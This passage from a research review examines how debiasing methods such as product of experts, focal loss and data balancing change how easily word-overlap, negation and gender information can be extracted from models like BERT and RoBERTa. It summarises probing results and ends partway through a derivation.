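Ordinary fine-tuning already makes word overlap much easier to extract, raising compression from 1.9 to 3.2. Debiasing raises it further, to between 3.6 and 4.9. The overlap probe has 18,542 training labels, so at a compression of 4.9 Alice can send Bob the labels in about 3,800 bits, compared with 5,800 for the ordinary model. The rise doesn't require a bias-only model designed around overlap, since the two highest scores come from models debiased with TinyBERT.

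Compression varies much less between seeds than HANS accuracy does. The ordinary model's accuracy on the overlap cases has a standard deviation of 18.8 points, so the 14-point gain from confidence regularisation could be partly due to chance. Confidence regularisation also raises compression from 3.2 to 4.6, which is well outside the variation between seeds.

The HANS gains may also overstate how much the models improved. A model can do better on the non-entailed pairs just by answering "entailment" less often. When Sanh and colleagues used product of experts with TinyBERT, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on HANS's non-entailed pairs but fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailed pairs. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), debiased versions of BERT-base consistently scored below 70% on HANS overall, where guessing gives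 50%.

### Results across all three datasets

Mendelson and Belinkov had enough examples to probe for word overlap and subsequences in MNLI and SNLI, and for negation in all three datasets. They tested predictions for the negation bias on FEVER-Symmetric and on "hard" subsets of MNLI and SNLI, which contain only examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The last column below gives the correlation between a debiased model's compression and its improvement on the relevant challenge set.

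| Probe | Dataset | Compression, pretrained | Compression, fine-tuned | Compression, debiased | Debiased models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 | 8 | 0.358 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 to 4.7 | 8 | 0.626 |
| Negation | MNLI | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60 to 2.85 | 7 | −0.257 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 to 5.8 | 7 | 0.752 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4 to 6.7 | 7 | 0.672 |
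| Negation | SNLI | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41 to 5.24 | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation | FEVER | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00 to 3.31 | 7 | 0.289 |

Mean compression was higher after debiasing in 46 of these 50 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same models appear under more than one probe. The increases also vary widely in size. Negation in SNLI became much easier to extract with every debiasing method, but several of the increases in FEVER are smaller than the ordinary model's standard deviation of 0.10.

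The four exceptions come from two models trained on SNLI. Confidence regularisation lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2 for overlap and from 5.4 to 4.4 for subsequences. Focal loss with a separately trained TinyBERT lowered it to 4.1 and 4.5. Both models still improved on HANS, scoring 62.0% and 55.7% on the overlap cases, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary model. Even with these losses, then, better predictions don't require a more extractable bias. Focal loss with TinyBERT also produced one of the highest compression scores on MNLI, so the method alone doesn't determine the outcome. Overlap was still far easier to extract from both SNLI models than from the pretrained model.

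Negation in MNLI shows the opposite mismatch. Compression rose for all seven debiased models, but accuracy on the hard subset stayed close to the original 76.7%, ranging from 75.6% to 77.8%. Confidence regularisation gave the highest compression, 2.85, with an accuracy of 76.6%. The negative correlation in this row mostly reflects small differences in accuracy, some of which may be noise.

### Does stronger debiasing expose more bias?

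Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that the more successful a method is at debiasing predictions, the more accessible it makes the bias. Six of the seven correlations are positive, from 0.289 to 0.757, which fits that conclusion. But each is calculated from only six to eight models. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation must exceed 0.811 with six models, 0.754 with seven and 0.707 with eight. None of the seven correlations does, although the one for overlap in SNLI comes very close.

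The correlations also compare the debiased models only with each other, so they leave out the jump between ordinary and debiased training, which is the more consistent result. Some model combinations are missing because they failed to converge. Most of these were versions of product of experts and focal loss with a bias-only model trained on a small sample.

Debiasing methods also differ in ways other than strength, so Mendelson and Belinkov varied strength within one method, raising γ in focal loss from 1 to 4. For an example with p_b = 0.9, this reduces the weight from 0.1 to 0.0001. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequences in MNLI. This is better evidence than the correlations that debiasing itself causes the rise, but it comes from one method and one dataset. It also relates compression to how strongly training discourages the bias, not to how well the resulting model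 does on HANS.

Debiasing might enrich a model's representations in general, making the bias clearer along with everything else. To check this, Mendelson and Belinkov applied nine probing tasks from SentEval, a collection of tests for linguistic properties, to the models trained on MNLI. For the tense of the main verb, compression was 3.05 in the pretrained model, 2.38 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.52 on average after debiasing. For whether the subject is singular or plural, it was 2.11, 1.83 and 1.96.

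They describe the differences between ordinary and debiased models as very subtle and generally within the spread between runs. But the debiased average is slightly higher on all nine tasks, so there may be a small general gain, though it would be too small to account for the main result. Compression rose by about 6% for tense and 7% for the number of the subject, compared with 13% to 53% for word overlap. It rose more for sentence length, from 1.49 to 2.24, but the ordinary model's score varied so much between seeds that the difference is hard to interpret.

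### Replication with BERT

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with BERT on the same three datasets. It tested reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation, each with the same TinyBERT as the bias-only model, and measured compression as Mendelson and Belinkov define it. The scores are means, and those for the ordinary model include the spread between runs.

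| Probe | Dataset | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | MNLI | 3.29 ± 0.16 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 4.34 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 3.21 ± 0.24 | 3.66 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Negation | MNLI | 2.44 ± 0.12 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.70 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 4.39 ± 0.17 | 4.72 | 4.78 | 5.20 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 5.10 ± 0.23 | 5.44 | 5.14 | 5.67 |
| Negation | SNLI | 4.08 ± 0.36 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.78 |
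| Negation | FEVER | 2.57 ± 0.08 | 2.68 | 2.77 | 2.82 |

All 21 mean compression scores for debiased models are higher than the ordinary model's. Five of the increases are smaller than the spread of the ordinary model's scores, and all five come from reweighting or product of experts. The clearest case is subsequences in SNLI, where product of experts raised compression only from 5.10 to 5.14. Probe accuracy rose less consistently. For overlap in SNLI, reweighting lowered it from 93.8% to 92.8%, although compression rose.

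Confidence regularisation raised compression the most in every row, including the SNLI rows where Mendelson and Belinkov had found that compression fell. The results may differ because of the bias-only model, which was TinyBERT in this study and a BERT trained on 3,000 examples in theirs. Neither paper tested that explanation.

Lyu and colleagues' results support the finding that debiasing generally makes bias easier to extract, but they do not show a close link between this effect and robustness. On MNLI, confidence regularisation improved HANS accuracy the least of the three methods, from 61.2% to 64.9%, while product of experts reached 67.3%. On FEVER, it also had the highest compression and the smallest improvement on the symmetric test. SNLI was the only dataset where the method that exposed the most bias also did best on the challenge set. Their own method, which trains on comparisons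 between examples, improved HANS accuracy while lowering compression, so debiasing does not inevitably make bias easier to extract.

### Newer models

RoBERTa is a successor to BERT with the same basic design and more pretraining. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and probed it for word overlap. Even without debiasing, RoBERTa-large relies on word overlap less than BERT-base does. It got 56.2% of HANS's non-entailed pairs right, compared with 12.9% for BERT-base.

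Overlap still became easier to extract. Compression was 3.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.9 with debiased focal loss and 4.2 with product of experts. Joshi and colleagues also tried subsampling, which needs no bias-only model. It drops training examples until every label is equally common at each level of overlap. This gave a compression of 3.6, close to ordinary fine-tuning. They do not report how much their results varied between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. With focal loss, the probe's accuracy also fell from 90.5% to 88.3% even though compression rose.

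RoBERTa-large, from 2019, appears to be the newest model on which anyone has repeated the comparison. Researchers still use the same debiasing methods and target the same biases. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies product of experts to ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters. Its bias-only model is a copy of ELECTRA-small that reads only the hypothesis. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) identifies lexical overlap as the most prominent biased feature in natural language inference.

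Recent evaluations still focus on predictions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose possible shortcuts in MNLI, then tested whether BERT and RoBERTa relied on them by editing each shortcut out of the text. A version of product of experts, whose bias-only model took the confirmed shortcuts as input, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa-base gained only 4.1 points from a baseline of 74.5%. These results don't show whether overlap also became easier to extract from the representations.

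## What happened to gender information inside debiased models?

Some of the early work on gender debiasing concerned static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Researchers usually measured a word's gender bias by projecting its vector onto a "gender direction":

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

All the vectors have length 1, so the result is positive if w is closer to "he" and negative if it is closer to "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method in 2016 that sets this number to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". GN-GloVe, from 2018, trains new vectors and pushes gender into a single coordinate, which users can discard. Both methods greatly reduced bias as measured by the formula.

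Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained after debiasing. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, leaving out explicitly gendered words, and had an algorithm sort the debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy after the 2016 method, compared with 99.9% before debiasing, and with 85.6% accuracy for GN-GloVe, compared with 100%. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy in predicting the words' original bias fell from 98.25% to 88.88% with the 2016 method and from 98.65% to 96.53% with GN-GloVe.

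Gender information survives because both methods move words relative to "he" and "she" but hardly change how close other words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's bias but doesn't determine it. In these tests, debiasing made gender somewhat harder to recover without fully removing it, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov later found that debiasing made dataset biases easier to extract.

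### Editing the training data

The word-vector methods were designed to remove bias from the vectors themselves. Orgad and colleagues instead debiased a model for a particular task and then checked what had happened to its vectors. Their debiasing methods all edit the training data before fine-tuning, so they require neither a bias-only model nor a change to the loss. The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, with ten random seeds for each version of the data.

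Scrubbing, one of three methods tried on the biographies, deletes first names and gendered words such as "he", "wife" and "Mr". For example, it turns the invented biography "Laura Hill studied in Boston, where she met her husband. She now treats children with cancer." into "Hill studied in Boston, where met. Now treats children with cancer." The text no longer states Hill's gender, although a reader might still guess it from what remains.

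Subsampling and oversampling give each occupation equal numbers of women and men without changing the wording of the biographies. About 15% of the software engineers in the biographies are women. If there were 1,000 software engineers, 150 women and 850 men, subsampling would discard 700 of the men's biographies. Oversampling would keep all the men's biographies and repeat the women's until there were 850, so each woman's biography would appear five or six times.

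For coreference resolution, they used two methods from Zhao and colleagues' work on WinoBias. Anonymisation removes named entities, such as people's names. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of an example with the male entities changed to female ones. For example, it keeps "The doctor said he was late" and adds "The doctor said she was late."

### Occupation prediction

The probe predicts the gender of the biography's subject from the vector that the classification head receives. The table lists the probe's compression score and four measures of bias in the model's predictions, each of which would be 0 for an unbiased model. The summed gap adds up the differences between women's and men's true positive rates across all occupations, ignoring their sign. The gap correlation measures how closely those differences follow the share of women in each occupation. A dagger marks a statistically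 significant change from ordinary training.

| Training data | Compression | Accuracy (%) | Summed gap | Gap correlation | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 ± 1.24 | 86.1 | 2.39 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 9.45 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 ± 0.14† | 85.1† | 2.02† | 0.70† | 0.30 | 4.93† |
| Subsampled | 3.57 ± 1.52 | 86.1 | 1.60† | 0.32† | 0.20† | 1.22† |
| Oversampled | 8.52 ± 2.35† | 85.2† | 2.15† | 0.73 | 0.31 | 8.32† |

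Subsampling reduced bias in the predictions the most, without lowering accuracy. It cut the average gap per occupation from about 8.5 percentage points (a summed gap of 2.39) to 5.7. But compression fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, well within the variation between runs. Scrubbing lowered compression far more than subsampling did but reduced bias in the predictions less.

Oversampling doubled compression. It improved some measures of bias slightly but increased the summed gap in false positive rates from 0.075 to 0.085. Across the individual models, compression explained at most 35% of the variation in any of the nine extrinsic measures, and less than 5% in either version of the true positive gap.

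According to Orgad and colleagues, subsampling works because gender no longer helps to predict the label once every occupation has as many women as men, even though gender is still in the text. Scrubbing removes the obvious signs of gender but leaves any remaining clues as well correlated with occupation as before. The researchers suggest that oversampling may work less well because the model is trained on the same few biographies repeatedly, which could encourage it to learn the correlations.

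They also trained only a classification head, leaving RoBERTa's pretrained vectors unchanged. The gap correlation was 0.84 and sufficiency was 12.0 with the original biographies, compared with 0.16 and 1.5 with subsampled biographies. Gender was equally easy to extract in both cases because the vectors were the same. A balanced dataset can therefore make predictions much less biased by changing only the head. Retraining the head of a fully fine-tuned model on the original data brought much of the bias back.

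The other two methods behaved differently when only the head was trained. Oversampling lowered sufficiency to 2.1, although it had barely helped when the whole model was trained. This fits the suggestion about repeated biographies, since a single linear layer has less capacity to memorise them. Scrubbing made sufficiency slightly worse, at 13.8, so its benefit seems to depend on changing the representation.

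The "doubling" under oversampling also depends on the comparison. Compression is 10.12 in pretrained RoBERTa, and ordinary fine-tuning removes much of that gender information, lowering compression below even the random network's 5.61. The oversampled model's compression is 8.52, so gender is easier to extract from it than from the ordinarily fine-tuned model, but harder than from pretrained RoBERTa. Oversampling may have preserved gender information that ordinary fine-tuning discards, rather than added any.

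### What scrubbing leaves behind

Even the scrubbed model, which had the lowest score in the table, retained gender information. A probe on its vectors identified gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% on the original data. Orgad and colleagues' wording suggests that the 68.8% comes from biographies with the gendered words deleted. If so, part of the drop in compression reflects words missing from the input rather than a change in the model. The 68.8% is also close to the 68.2% that De-Arteaga and colleagues had reached by classifying scrubbed text directly.

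To find the remaining clues, Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the words in the scrubbed biographies. They deleted the ten most predictive words for each gender, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process. Words such as "children", "families" and "nurse" predicted women, and "software", "sports" and "chief" predicted men. Many of these words reflect which occupations women and men have, so they repeated the analysis on nurses' biographies alone. There, "midwife" and "faculty" predicted women, and "emergency", "forces" and "president" predicted men.

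"Husband" was at the top of both lists for women, although scrubbing should have deleted it. This may be partly because the list of words to scrub was too limited. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) found that the scrubbed text supplied with the biographies omits only a very limited set of gendered words, and they extended the list for their own experiments. But a longer list of gendered words would not remove "software" or "emergency", and deleting those would also remove evidence about the person's occupation.

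### Coreference resolution

For this task, Orgad and colleagues trained on OntoNotes, a general corpus with 625,000 sentences, and tested on WinoBias. The probe here predicts an occupation's stereotypical gender, so a high score means the model distinguishes "nurse" from "carpenter" by stereotype, not that it tracks a person's gender.

The next table uses the same measures where they apply. The F1 gap is the difference in F1 score between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it.

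| Training data | Compression | F1 on OntoNotes | F1 gap on WinoBias | Summed gap | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 ± 0.10 | 76.4 | 6.6 | 4.88 | 1.25 | 8.68 |
| Anonymised | 2.07 ± 0.10† | 76.5 | 7.3 | 4.87 | 1.34 | 8.82 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 1.50 ± 0.08† | 77.2† | 2.3† | 2.04† | 0.54† | 1.67† |
| Both | 1.54 ± 0.10† | 77.2† | 2.4† | 2.01† | 0.56† | 1.56† |

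Counterfactual augmentation reduced bias in both the model's predictions and its internal representations. It cut the F1 gap by about two thirds and compression from 1.98 to 1.50, and slightly improved the model's performance on the task. Adding anonymisation made little further difference.

Anonymisation alone raised compression to 2.07. The increase is statistically significant, but it is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Anonymisation is also a poor example of debiasing that exposes a bias, because it didn't debias the predictions. None of the measures in the table improved significantly, and the correlation between the model's true positive gaps and the share of women in each occupation rose from 0.65 to 0.71.

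Fine-tuning itself roughly doubled compression, from 0.96 in the pretrained model, whereas it had lowered compression on the biographies. The training corpus, OntoNotes, contains more male than female pronouns and is more likely to refer to men by their profession, so the model may have picked up the association there.

Compression was much more closely related to bias in the predictions here than in the biographies. It explained 82% of the variation in the F1 gap and 78% to 84% for most other measures, but at most 22% for the measures that compare the model's errors with labour statistics. The averages in the table also form two pairs, one with counterfactual augmentation and one without, that differ on both compression and bias. Two well-separated groups can produce high percentages even if compression and bias are barely related within each group.

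### No single direction

Orgad and colleagues conclude that some debiasing strategies increased intrinsic bias while others decreased it. They note that this differs from Mendelson and Belinkov's result for dataset biases. They leave to future work the question of why debiasing affects extractability differently for social bias and dataset bias.

Debiasing had mixed effects on how easily gender information could be extracted. Of the six edited training sets, three lowered gender compression (scrubbing, counterfactual augmentation, and augmentation with anonymisation), two raised it (oversampling and anonymisation), and subsampling made no significant difference. The rise from oversampling was proportionally larger than any that debiasing caused for word overlap in MNLI. These results don't support the claim that debiasing exposes dataset biases and hides social ones. An explanation is still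 needed for why compression rose almost uniformly in the dataset-bias experiments but not in the gender experiments.

Even for gender alone, the results show no consistent relationship between debiasing and compression. Less biased predictions accompanied lower compression under counterfactual augmentation, almost unchanged compression under subsampling, and, on some measures, higher compression under oversampling. Orgad and colleagues repeated the occupation experiment with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and report consistent trends. Compression was an even weaker guide to bias in DeBERTa's predictions, explaining less than 9% of the variation in every measure before they retrained the head.

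### Changing the loss instead of the data

In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) applied debiased focal loss to social bias. They replaced the bias-only model with a detector, a second classifier that takes the main model's vectors as input. In one version, the detector predicts the person's gender, and examples that make gender obvious get less weight in training.

The other version, which gives the paper its name, needs no gender labels. Its detector uses the main model's vector to predict whether the main model will get the example right. The detector isn't given the task's labels, so if it can predict success, the main model is probably relying on something simple. In both versions, unlike in adversarial training, training the detector never changes the main model's vectors.

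They tested BERT on the biographies and on predicting the sentiment of tweets, with African American English as a proxy for the writer's race. On both tasks and with both detectors, gender or race became harder to extract as they raised γ, the exponent in the loss, although the scores were noisy at some values. On the biographies, the gender detector reduced sufficiency from 1.56 to 0.71, and the detector without gender labels reduced it to 1.10. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.4% with the first detector and 82.6% with the second. To check whether reweighting of any kind would reduce bias, they also trained a detector on random labels, and the resulting model was no less biased than the ordinary one.

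This is a second way to lower gender compression during fine-tuning. It is more surprising than the first because focal loss had made word overlap easier to extract.

### Debiasing before fine-tuning

Other researchers debiased the pretrained model itself, before it learned any task. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used the same kind of compression probe on the biographies. In ordinary BERT-large, gender compression in the final layer was 23.08. Counterfactual augmentation lowered it much more when used throughout pretraining (to 11.98) than when added afterwards (to 20.34).

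They also found one increase. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and some researchers use extra dropout to try to weaken gender associations. Applying it to BERT-base after pretraining raised final-layer compression from 23.47 to 24.63, yet the same model showed slightly less bias on three tests of its word predictions. So a bias can become slightly easier to extract from inside a model while becoming slightly less visible in its output, as with many dataset biases. But the rise was only 5%, and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar don't report how much results varied between runs.

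Their results also support the comparison with pretrained RoBERTa above. Fine-tuning on the biographies without debiasing substantially lowered gender compression in BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base, often to below that of a network that started from random weights. They infer that much of the bias in a fine-tuned model may come from its classification head.

Tokpo and colleagues built a stricter probe. They trained it to distinguish the vectors of explicitly female words, such as "she" and "woman", from those of male words, then tested it on stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences with no gendered words. The probe can beat chance, which is about 50%, only if the model represents "nurse" somewhat as it represents "woman".

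| Debiasing method | BERT-large: accuracy (%) | BERT-large: confidence | ALBERT-large: accuracy (%) | ALBERT-large: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0.20 | 83 | 0.33 |
| Context-debias | 62 | 0.16 | 63 | 0.19 |
| Sent-debias | 76 | 0.02 | 82 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 75 | 0.16 | 63 | 0.12 |

Context-debias retrains the model so that the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gendered words. Sent-debias subtracts a gender direction from the finished vectors, much like the 2016 method for word embeddings. Confidence is the average distance of the probe's probabilities from 0.5.

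The probe's accuracy fell in every case, but sometimes only by a point or two. With Sent-debias, its probabilities were very close to 0.5 but fell on the correct side about as often as before. The stereotype was weaker but no less consistent, so a new classifier could still detect it. After fine-tuning on the biographies, none of the three methods significantly narrowed the gap in true positive rates on its own. In BERT-large, the gap was 0.135 without debiasing and between 0.132 and 0.140 with it.

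### Gender knowledge and gender bias

None of these probes shows how much of the gender information it detects is a problem. A language model needs to know that "sister" goes with "she", but it should not assume the same of "nurse". In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) call the first association factual gender and the second stereotypical gender. They studied how two larger, more recent models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, produce each.

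Researchers compared prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". For each type of prompt, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections inside the model that recovers at least 80% of its behaviour. The circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama, the circuit for predicting gender from a stereotyped word fully recovered the model's performance on prompts where a pronoun indicated the gender.

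Veloso and Schütze then switched off the neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers, a technique that others had proposed for debiasing. The models also became much worse at factual gender, but some bias benchmarks did not show the damage because they count a weaker preference for either gender as an improvement. The study did not use probes, so it doesn't show whether gender became easier or harder to extract. But its results make a drop in gender compression harder to interpret, because the model may have lost some factual knowledge, such as that sisters are female, as well as the stereotype that nurses are.

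## Why would a debiased model keep a feature it should not rely on?

A model may need a feature to make a decision even if that feature is a poor basis for the decision on its own. Joshi and colleagues use this to explain why word overlap stays in a debiased model's vectors. A model can't judge entailment without taking account of which words the two sentences share, but it goes wrong when it relies on that overlap alone.

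### Necessity and sufficiency

To make the distinction exact, Joshi and colleagues borrow two quantities from the study of causation. Both concern what would happen to the correct label if somebody edited the text. Let xᵢ be the feature, x₋ᵢ the rest of the text and y the label. Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) is the label the example would have if an editor set the feature to xᵢ. The probability of necessity is

PN = p( Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y = y )

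It applies to examples that have both the feature and the label, and it is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = p( Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y )

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. PS and the probability of necessity (PN) are both averaged over contexts. A necessary feature, in the sense used here, has a high PN and a low PS. An irrelevant feature is low on both.

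The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, so "not" has a high probability of necessity (PN). Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is low, because adding "not" to a hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction. By contrast, "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" would be a positive review with any director's name, and adding Spielberg's name to a bad review doesn't make it good, so his name has both a low PN and a low PS.

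A feature's relevance in a particular example can differ from its relevance on average. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the word "angrily" creates the contradiction and "not" makes no difference. A film title is usually irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in a review that compares another film to *Titanic*.

Word overlap is harder to classify, because removing it means changing the words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor." Changing one shared word to give "The teacher paid the doctor" makes the pair neutral, while "An actor paid the doctor" is still entailed. Most replacements aren't synonyms, so overlap has a high PN. To check this, Joshi and colleagues used a language model to fill in replacement words, then labelled 20 of the edited examples themselves. They estimated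 a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for a punctuation mark they had added artificially. Twenty examples are enough to show that negation and overlap both have a PN above 0, but too few to show which is higher.

A necessary feature may also have a misleading correlation with the label. For example, the word "not" changes what a hypothesis means, but crowd workers also overused it when they had to invent contradictions. Balancing the dataset removes only the correlation the crowd workers introduced.

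### A feature that predicts nothing alone

Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two features, A and B, is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive or, or XOR.

| A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the label is 1 half the time whether B is 0 or 1. B alone doesn't help predict the label, so this dataset would pass Gardner and colleagues' test for spurious correlations. But changing B always changes the label, so no model can solve the task without using B.

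Joshi and colleagues built two artificial tasks to compare such a feature with an irrelevant one. Each input was a sequence of ten integers from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the biased feature was the presence of the number 2. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two integers matched, so the number 2 was irrelevant. In the other, the label was 1 if either the first two integers matched or the sequence contained a 2, but not both. They generated training sets with correlations between the number 2 and the label ranging from none to strong. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, on each set and measured compression with a linear probe.

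When the number 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened. In the XOR task, where it was necessary, it was easy to extract at every correlation strength, including zero. This supports the claim that balancing the data doesn't remove a necessary feature.

The XOR task doesn't reproduce the effect that Mendelson and Belinkov found, however. Compression stayed high in the XOR task as the correlation weakened, whereas debiasing usually made word overlap easier to extract. XOR is also an extreme case, because B affects the label in every example. On a strict reading of the definition, B is even sufficient, because whenever B and the label are both 0, setting B to 1 makes the label 1. Negation in real sentences affects the label much less regularly.

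### Word overlap and exclamation marks

Joshi and colleagues made the same comparison on real text, using RoBERTa-large and MNLI. They created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, so that it appeared in 25% of the examples and 90% of those were labeled neutral. Besides the methods described earlier, they tested Group-DRO, which keeps increasing the weight of whichever group of examples the model currently does worst on. The table gives compression scores.

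| Training method | Word overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

No method made overlap or negation harder to extract. Subsampling and Group-DRO made "!!" much harder to extract, as expected for an irrelevant feature. With focal loss, however, compression for "!!" rose slightly when it should have fallen.

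The rise in compression from 47.6 to 48.5 is tiny. If the probes used the same 2% first block as Mendelson and Belinkov's, no score could exceed 50, and small differences near that limit mean very little. The probe needed 20.6 bits per 1,000 labels instead of 21.0, compared with 23.3 after product of experts, 68 after Group-DRO and 98 after subsampling. So focal loss and product of experts both left "!!" about as easy to extract as before, which needs explaining whether or not the score rose. Even after subsampling, a probe could detect "!!" with 97.7% accuracy.

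Subsampling directly breaks the correlation between overlap and the label, yet compression barely rose for overlap and did not change for negation. Necessity can explain why these scores did not fall, but the larger increases under the other methods need a further explanation.

One possible cause is that debiasing makes a model learn more combinations of features. When training gives more weight to high-overlap pairs that are not entailments, a model has to combine overlap with word order or grammar to classify them correctly. Joshi and colleagues call such a combination a composite feature, and point out that a probe could detect "not" from a feature that represents "not good". If a debiased model has more composites that include overlap, a probe has more features from which it could detect overlap.

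Another of their experiments gives this some support. They trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appeared in the premise, then tested it on pairs with less than 20% overlap. The labels were balanced, so overlap and label were uncorrelated in training. The model still did poorly on the low-overlap pairs, especially the entailments. These can require knowledge of words, such as that "whole" and "entire" mean the same thing, or of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. When they split the data by "!!" instead, accuracy hardly differed between the groups. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs evidently require partly different skills, so telling them apart is useful to a model even when the data is balanced.

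### Using a feature without keeping it

A model may need a feature at an early stage of its computation and no longer have it in the final vector. A small network can solve the XOR task with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, A − B)

h₂ = max(0, B − A)

label = h₁ + h₂

When A and B are equal, both units are 0, so the network represents the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically. A probe on the two units can recover B in at most 75% of cases, although the network always predicts the label correctly. If another layer kept only the sum h₁ + h₂, a probe on that layer could do no better than chance at recovering B.

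How much information a trained network discards depends partly on its design. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes. They then tested whether a linear classifier could recover other groupings of the clusters from the hidden layer. Training made these groupings easier to recover in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones unchanged, but harder in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large positive and negative inputs.

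When Alleman and colleagues arranged the clusters as an XOR problem, neither type of network had a hidden layer that mirrored the labels, because one layer isn't enough to turn XOR inputs into such a simple arrangement. BERT-base has 12 layers and RoBERTa-large has 24, so they have far more layers in which to use a feature and then drop it. Researchers have often observed an extreme form of this, known as neural collapse, in which long training leaves only label information in the final layer. A model that needs a feature can therefore have a high compression score in its final layer, but the need doesn't guarantee one.

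The reverse can happen too, since an irrelevant feature may be worth keeping if it is mixed up with useful evidence. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give an example with a label y, a nuisance z and two measurements:

x₁ = y − z + noise

x₂ = y + z + noise

Adding x₁ and x₂ cancels z, so a model could use the sum to pass on only information about y. But in Puli and colleagues' example, x₂ is less noisy than x₁, so the most accurate predictor gives it more weight, and some of z remains in the result even when y and z are unrelated. Balanced data removes the reason to use z as a clue to the label, but the model can still have other reasons to represent it. Puli and colleagues also show that a predictor of this kind can do worse than one that ignores the input if the relation between y and z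 later changes.

### Compensating for the bias-only model

Product of experts may give the main model a separate reason to track overlap. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities, and the best possible product is the true probability of each label given the whole input. The main model therefore has to supply whatever the bias-only model leaves out. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, state the result:

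p_m(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / p_b(y | x)

They use this formula to study accuracy. What follows about extractability is a derivation from it, not a published finding.

Reduce the task to two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Suppose the whole input makes entailment 99% likely whether or not there is full word overlap, while the bias-only model gives entailment 90% with overlap and 50% without. The main model's ideal output is then

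with overlap: (0.99/0.9) : (0.01/0.1) = 1.1 : 0.1, or about 92% entailment

without overlap: (0.99/0.5) : (0.01/0.5) = 1.98 : 0.02, or 99% entailment

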